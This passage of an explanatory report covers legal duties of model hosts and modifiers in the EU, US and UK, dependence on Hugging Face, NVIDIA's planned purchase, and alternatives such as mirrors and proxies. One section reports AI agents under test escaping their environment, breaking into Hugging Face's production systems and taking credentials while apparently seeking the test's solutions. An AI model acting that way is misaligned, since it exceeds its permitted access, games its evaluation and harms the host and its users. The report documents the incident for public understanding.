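The exemption also doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Their providers must assess and reduce serious risks whatever licence they choose, but they can't ensure that safeguards stay in place once the weights are public.

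### When someone who modifies a model takes on duties

Most people who publish derived models have no provider duties under the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one third of the compute (the total number of arithmetic operations) used to train the original.

Take a model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate is six operations per weight for each token:

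6 × 8×10^9 × 15×10^12 = 7.2×10^23 operations

The threshold for modifying it is one third of that, or 2.4×10^23. Suppose that a developer fine-tunes the whole model on 100 million tokens:

6 × 8×10^9 × 10^8 = 4.8×10^18 operations

The developer would need 50,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. Quantised copies and ordinary adapters also fall far below it.

If the person modifying a model doesn't know how much compute the original took, the substitute threshold is one third of 10^25 operations for an original with systemic risk and one third of 10^23 otherwise, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*. For those who exceed the threshold, the obligations apply only to their own changes, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The guidelines aren't legally binding. The Commission bases its enforcement on them,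 but a court could read the Act differently.

Compute is easy to count but is a poor measure of how much a modification matters. A developer can greatly change a model's safety by removing its refusals with a tiny fraction of the original compute. The publisher of that version would not take on the duties that would apply to a company that used a third of the original compute to teach a model Finnish.

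### A host's duties under the Digital Services Act

Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a host isn't liable for illegal content from its users if it doesn't know about the content or acts quickly after learning of it. Article 8 bars governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store. Article 6 covers only content that users provide, so NVIDIA couldn't use its protection for NVIDIA's own models on NGC.

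Article 16 requires a host to let anyone report illegal content electronically. The process goes roughly like this:

1. The person gives the exact address of the content and explains why they think it is illegal.
2. The host confirms receipt, if the person has left contact details.
3. The host makes a timely and careful decision and tells the person the result.
4. If the host removes or restricts the content, Article 17 requires it to give the uploader its reasons.

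Larger platforms must also let people appeal. Hugging Face's policy commits it to taking part in good faith if a dispute goes to an independent settlement body (ConductAtlas, *EU Digital Services Act Dispute Resolution Right*).

A report makes the host legally aware of illegal content only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. An abusive image in a Space's gallery would usually meet this test. A model that could produce such an image might not. A general language model without refusals almost certainly wouldn't, so Hugging Face could leave it online after a report without losing its protection from liability.

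The Act also requires hosts to apply their own rules carefully, objectively and proportionately. The publisher of the deleted GLM-5.3 model might cite this requirement to ask why Hugging Face left similar models online. It is less clear that a victim could use it to force a removal, since it is mainly meant to protect users from arbitrary restrictions.

The strictest duties, which include assessing risks to society, apply to platforms that the Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In 2023, Gorwa and Veale thought Hugging Face was probably well below this number. The threshold suits social networks better than model hubs, because one developer can download a model and build a service that reaches millions of people who never visit the hub.

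### The EU's ban on nudification systems

The European Parliament approved a more specific rule on 16 June 2026. Bouchaud and Semenzin describe it as a ban on AI systems designed to create non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material, and on systems without reasonable safeguards against producing such content. It was due to apply from 2 December, once the Council of the EU had formally adopted it.

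The ban covers AI systems, which the AI Act distinguishes from models. A model becomes a system when somebody adds other parts, such as a user interface. A nudification Space is therefore an obvious target, and its author is the first person responsible. It is harder to say whether the ban covers weights on their own. The Next Web similarly points out that if regulators ban one application, the model behind it is still available for the next.

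Hugging Face's position is also uncertain. Gorwa and Veale considered whether a hub could count as a "distributor" of AI systems, which would bring additional duties, but thought this would conflict with the protection hosts have for users' uploads. But EU product-safety law lets regulators order takedowns and require a host to cooperate, so they could act against a Space without proving that Hugging Face had broken the ban.

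### American and British rules

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for what their users publish. It doesn't apply to federal crimes or intellectual property claims. Courts haven't settled whether it covers an image that an AI system generates on the host's own computers, as happens in a Hugging Face Space.

Several other laws reach hosts in particular situations:

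| Law | What it requires or forbids | Does it cover models? |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Covered platforms must remove a non-consensual intimate image, real or AI-generated, within 48 hours of a valid request | Not clearly, because it concerns images and not the tools that make them |
| US Digital Millennium Copyright Act | Hosts keep their protection from copyright claims if they remove infringing material after a notice | Yes, if the files infringe copyright, which is often disputed |
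| UK Online Safety Act | Services where users share content must assess the risk of illegal content and remove it quickly once they know of it | Partly: "content" includes data of any kind, but sharing the model has to be an offence |
| UK Protection of Children Act | Nobody may distribute indecent images of children, including data that can be converted into one | Possibly: Gorwa and Veale think it would cover a generative model in some conditions |

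The UK and the US first passed laws against the images that nudification tools produce. Transformer found in June 2026 that sharing such images was illegal in both countries, and that creating them was illegal in the UK and some American states. Neither country had an explicit ban in force on distributing the tools, though the UK had passed one that had not yet taken effect.

An uploader who advertises a model for cyberattacks takes a greater legal risk in Britain than one who calls it "uncensored". The Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a program or data while believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. EU countries have similar laws against supplying tools made mainly for hacking, if the supplier intends them to be used that way. The main American hacking law does not generally ban distributing attack tools, but someone who knowingly helps with a particular attack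 can be prosecuted.

None of these laws clearly prohibits publishing a general language model that does not refuse requests, or clearly requires Hugging Face to remove one. The decision therefore depends mostly on how the company interprets "designed" in its own policy, and it has not explained which models the term covers.

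## What follows from so many users depending on one hub?

When Hugging Face is unreachable, a lot of AI software can't fetch its models, because popular libraries download from there by default. An outage, a break-in, a change of owner or a government block on the site can therefore affect people who use this software but never chose Hugging Face themselves.

### How software comes to depend on Hugging Face

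A call such as from_pretrained("Qwen/Qwen2-7B") contains no web address, so the transformers library fills in Hugging Face's. vLLM does the same. The monitoring company Checkly tests the hub's models API rather than its website, because transformers uses this API to look up downloads and a failure there can break a training run. Google's and Microsoft's cloud services also offer models from Hugging Face, so their customers can depend on the hub without using it directly.

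The effect of an outage depends mostly on whether a machine has already cached the model. If it has, the transformers library can normally use the cached files. A newly started machine has an empty cache, and companies constantly start new machines to run software tests and to add servers when traffic rises. During an outage, their existing servers keep answering requests, but they can't add servers, and their tests fail even though the code hasn't changed.

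### Outages and national blocks

The recorded outages were mostly short or regional. IsDown's *Outage in Hugging Face* (2026) records a major outage on 26 February 2026 that lasted eight minutes, and its *Outage in Hugging Face* (2025) records about three hours of degraded service on 20 October 2025.

Pingoru's *Is Hugging Face down?* reproduces the company's own notices. On 7 August 2026, some downloads through Singapore failed in short bursts, and Hugging Face added capacity there. From 22 to 25 September, downloads in the Asia-Pacific region were slow but still finished. Pingoru also gives an uptime of 98.89% over 90 days. Taken literally, that is a day of downtime:

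90 × 24 hours × 1.11% ≈ 24 hours

But the figure covers 13 services, including rented graphics processors, so it doesn't show how often model downloads fail. User complaints are also weak evidence. IsDown's *Hugging Face Status. Is Hugging Face Down?* lists one about a failed download of "bert-uncased", but the well-known model is called "bert-base-uncased", so the user may have got the name wrong.

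A national block can last much longer than an outage. Users in mainland China lost direct access to Hugging Face in 2023, and many turned to an unofficial mirror or to ModelScope. The United States could also impose restrictions. According to The Energy Mag, NVIDIA warned in a filing about its planned purchase of Hugging Face that governments might restrict open models. Chinese models make up a large share of downloads, so a ban on distributing them would affect many users.

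AI-Radar raises the same possibility and cites the takedown of Fable, an Anthropic model, as a warning. The comparison is loose because Anthropic runs Fable on its own servers and can switch it off. A ban on an open model would stop new downloads from Hugging Face but leave existing copies working.

### The intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and got into Hugging Face's production systems, apparently looking for the test's solutions. They entered on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

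The public account began with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and grew over the following weeks. Schneier (2026) quotes the summary of the company's later timeline in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, and Dubach compares the successive versions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI then published its own technical report.

| Date | Source | What it added |
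|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and was still checking whether the intrusion affected customers. |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own models were responsible. |
| 27 July | Hugging Face | The agents had accessed five customer datasets, records of dataset searches, an internal database and a few source-code repositories. They had also obtained write permissions. |
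| 30 July | Hugging Face | A correction: the five datasets only appeared to be connected with the test's solutions. |
| August | OpenAI | The agents had run code on 41 of the programs that process datasets, gained administrator-level access to one cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. |

The first disclosure was reasonable for its date, but anyone who read only that one would have underestimated the intrusion. Dubach points out that the figure of five covers only customer datasets, not everything the agents reached. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 attempts to read stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still got one object containing 136 keys.

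Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models, which is the most important finding for people who download them. It also found no unauthorised change in the software packages it distributes. Both findings depend on the company's records and on the systems it examined. The agents had write permissions, so they may have been able to make changes. They were looking for test answers, and an intruder who wanted to poison a popular model might have taken more care to hide the change.

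Outsiders could check some of this. If an intruder uploaded new weights in the normal way, the change would appear in the repository's history. A user could detect a secretly replaced file by comparing its hash with one recorded before July, or by checking the publisher's signature. But few users keep such records and few publishers sign their models, so for most of the hub's three million models, the public has to rely on Hugging Face's investigation.

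The agents also obtained 14 Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed online, and confirmed that the accounts had write access. Anyone with such a credential can change that user's models without breaking into Hugging Face. The company advised all users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

### NVIDIA's agreement to buy Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, NVIDIA announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to retaining employees, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). The price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue of roughly $150 million. Estrada (2026) concludes that NVIDIA values the company's position at the centre of open AI more than its current business.

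NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has publicly pledged that Hugging Face would stay open to models from every developer and continue to support other companies' clouds and processors, and that nobody would have to use NVIDIA's hardware to build on it. Huang also writes that the approach came from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue.

Some of the money from the sale would go to NVIDIA's competitors. AMD, Intel and Qualcomm all invested in Hugging Face's most recent funding round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026). They would gain as shareholders but would then depend on a rival to distribute the models that people run on their chips.

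NVIDIA expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve. Huang left the chief executive's post on 12 November and returned on 1 December, and Delangue has said this did not stop the plan.

The US Justice Department is asking questions about the deal, according to a 28 October Reuters report that cited two unnamed people. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) relays that officials want to know whether NVIDIA would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether it could use Hugging Face to hurt rivals. The department declined to comment. It has not sued to stop the purchase, and such questions don't always lead to a lawsuit. It has also been investigating NVIDIA's deals and sales practices for years, and France has its own antitrust investigation.

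In *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line*, MLex expects neutrality between different makers' hardware to be the central issue in both the American and European reviews.

Political pressure on NVIDIA has since increased. Common Dreams' *'Too Big and Too Powerful'* (2026) reported on 3 December that Senator Elizabeth Warren had suggested breaking up the company. Warren was responding to reports of illegal chip sales to China and to questions about Huang, so her suggestion is weak evidence of what regulators will decide about Hugging Face.

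### The competition concern

NVIDIA could favour its own products without breaking any of Huang's pledges. MindStudio, a software company, worries less about a ban on rival models than about a "slow tilt in discoverability", in which models optimised for NVIDIA's chips load faster and get featured more often. With more than three million models on the site, a small change to the trending order or the default search results could determine which ones most people see.

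Default settings could have a similar effect. Suppose the example code on every model's page were written for NVIDIA processors. Developers with AMD processors could still run the models but would have to work out the right settings, and some would buy NVIDIA's chips next time. Fortune (2026) describes the industry's big debate about the deal as being over this kind of subtle influence.

Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) predicts that NVIDIA will learn from usage data which models are trending and which datasets customers download. Anyone can already see download counts, so NVIDIA's advantage would come from information that isn't public, such as which companies are testing which models. Some of NVIDIA's competitors may also keep unreleased models in private repositories on Hugging Face. Huang's announcement contains no pledge about usage data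 or rankings.

NVIDIA has good reasons to keep the hub neutral. Michael Monaghan, a partner at the investment firm Founder ETFs, told Axios that the hub keeps its developers by staying neutral. NVIDIA also usually sells more processors when open models spread, no matter who made them. This gives it a strong reason not to damage the hub, but a much weaker one to treat AMD's chips as well as its own.

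In *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face*, the Italian company noze compares the deal with NVIDIA's attempt to buy Arm, which NVIDIA abandoned in 2022. NVIDIA's competitors used Arm's designs in their own chips, whereas Hugging Face distributes models to people who already have chips. Regulators typically ask for guarantees of interoperability and equal access in deals like the Hugging Face one, according to noze.

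noze also proposes three ways to check the pledges from the code:

- The setting that redirects downloads to a mirror should still work.
- The API should stay the one that libraries call today.
- Model cards should continue to accept instructions for running models on any maker's processors.

Any programmer could run these three tests in an afternoon, but NVIDIA could pass them all and still change the rankings. To detect that, outsiders would have to start saving the search results and trending lists regularly before the deal closes, then compare them later.

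### The case for the deal

Hugging Face gives away a service that is expensive to run. Its revenue works out at very little for each user:

$150 million ÷ 18 million users ≈ $8 per user a year

That money has to pay for storage, network traffic and staff, when a single download can be 16 GB. Huang offers NVIDIA's infrastructure and engineers to improve reliability, safety and model evaluation. The hub needs help with all three, because its Singapore capacity ran short in August, the July intruder got administrator-level access, and somebody has to review the malware scanners' many false alarms. But Huang's announcement includes no budget for any of this.

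An owner that makes its money elsewhere can also afford to keep the hub free. An independent company might eventually have to charge for downloads or delete old models. But NVIDIA isn't the only company that could fund the hub. Salesforce reportedly tried to buy Hugging Face too, and its ownership would have raised fewer questions about hardware because it doesn't sell AI chips.

### Mirrors

A mirror is a site that serves copies of Hugging Face's files from another address. Users can switch to one with a single setting, without changing their code:

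```
export HF_ENDPOINT=MIRROR_ADDRESS
```

A mirror is the cheapest way around a national block or a slow connection. It helps less in an outage if it copies models only on request, because it won't have the ones nobody has asked for. Mirroring everything would be very expensive. The GGUF repositories that Düzgün scanned in November held 2.56 petabytes, enough to fill 128 disks of 20 TB each, not counting backups or the millions of other repositories.

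Users also have to trust whoever runs the mirror. The operator could alter files, and the library may send the operator the user's access token when downloading a gated model. A full commit hash from Hugging Face isn't enough protection if the operator controls which files the mirror returns for it. The user has to compare the files' hashes with a list from a source other than the mirror.

### ModelScope and other hubs

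According to MindStudio, ModelScope is the most commonly cited alternative to Hugging Face. It works during a Hugging Face outage and has its own search and rankings, so it is one of the few options that would limit NVIDIA's influence over what people find. However, it has only about 3% as many repositories as Hugging Face in the count by Siddiq and colleagues. Alibaba backs ModelScope and publishes the Qwen models, so users who worry about a hub owner having products to promote would have the same worry there.

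MindStudio argues that weights are much harder to move away from a platform than code is. This seems only partly right, since a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 was soon online again after Runway deleted the original. It is harder to move the discussions, the links between base models and derived ones, and the Hugging Face names that developers have written into their programs.

A peer-to-peer network has no central owner. With Noema Atlas, an open-source program that AI-Radar describes, users send verified weights directly from one machine to another. Such a network would be hard for a government or company to shut down, but a model stays available only while somebody is sharing it. Popular models would probably stay available, but many rarely downloaded ones might not.

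### Company proxies

A company can put its own server, called a proxy, between its programs and Hugging Face. The first time somebody requests an approved model, the proxy downloads and keeps it. Every later request gets the stored copy, even if Hugging Face is down or the publisher has deleted the repository. Unlike a public mirror, the proxy needs to hold only the models the company uses, so storage is cheap. Fifty models of 16 GB each take up:

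50 × 16 GB = 800 GB

Staff time costs more, because somebody has to decide which models to approve, test new versions and remove bad ones. If Hugging Face disables a malicious model, the company's copy stays in use until an employee notices. The proxy also needs security updates. OpenAI's report on the July intrusion describes previously unknown flaws in the program OpenAI used as a proxy for software packages.

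### Container registries

Many companies already have a container registry and can store models in it too. The registry identifies each package by a SHA-256 hash, so a server can request exactly the version the company tested. The company's existing tools for access control and signing can usually handle models. NGC combines models and containers in one catalogue, and Hippius' *Hugging Face Alternatives* advertises another combined registry to developers who are uneasy about NVIDIA's purchase.

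The drawback is that somebody has to repackage each model. The transformers library can't load a model by name from a container registry, so the company also needs a step to unpack the files. The model card and the record of the base model are lost unless the packager copies them. Ordinary registries also lack Xet's chunking, so a small change to a large file generally means storing the whole file again.

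| Option | Works if Hugging Face is down? | Reduces NVIDIA's influence over which models people find? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | For models it has already copied | No | Trusting the operator |
| ModelScope | For models it has | Yes | Far fewer models, and an owner with its own models to promote |
| Peer-to-peer network | For models that somebody is sharing | No | Rare models may disappear |
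| Company proxy | For models it has stored | No | Staff time for approvals and updates |
| Container registry | For models the company has packaged | No | Repackaging every model |

A company that runs a few dozen models can get through an outage or a deletion with a proxy or container registry. Its developers would still look for new models on Hugging Face, because most publishers upload them there. Publishers could reduce this dependence by also uploading to a second hub, but few users would benefit unless the popular libraries made it as easy to load models from that hub.
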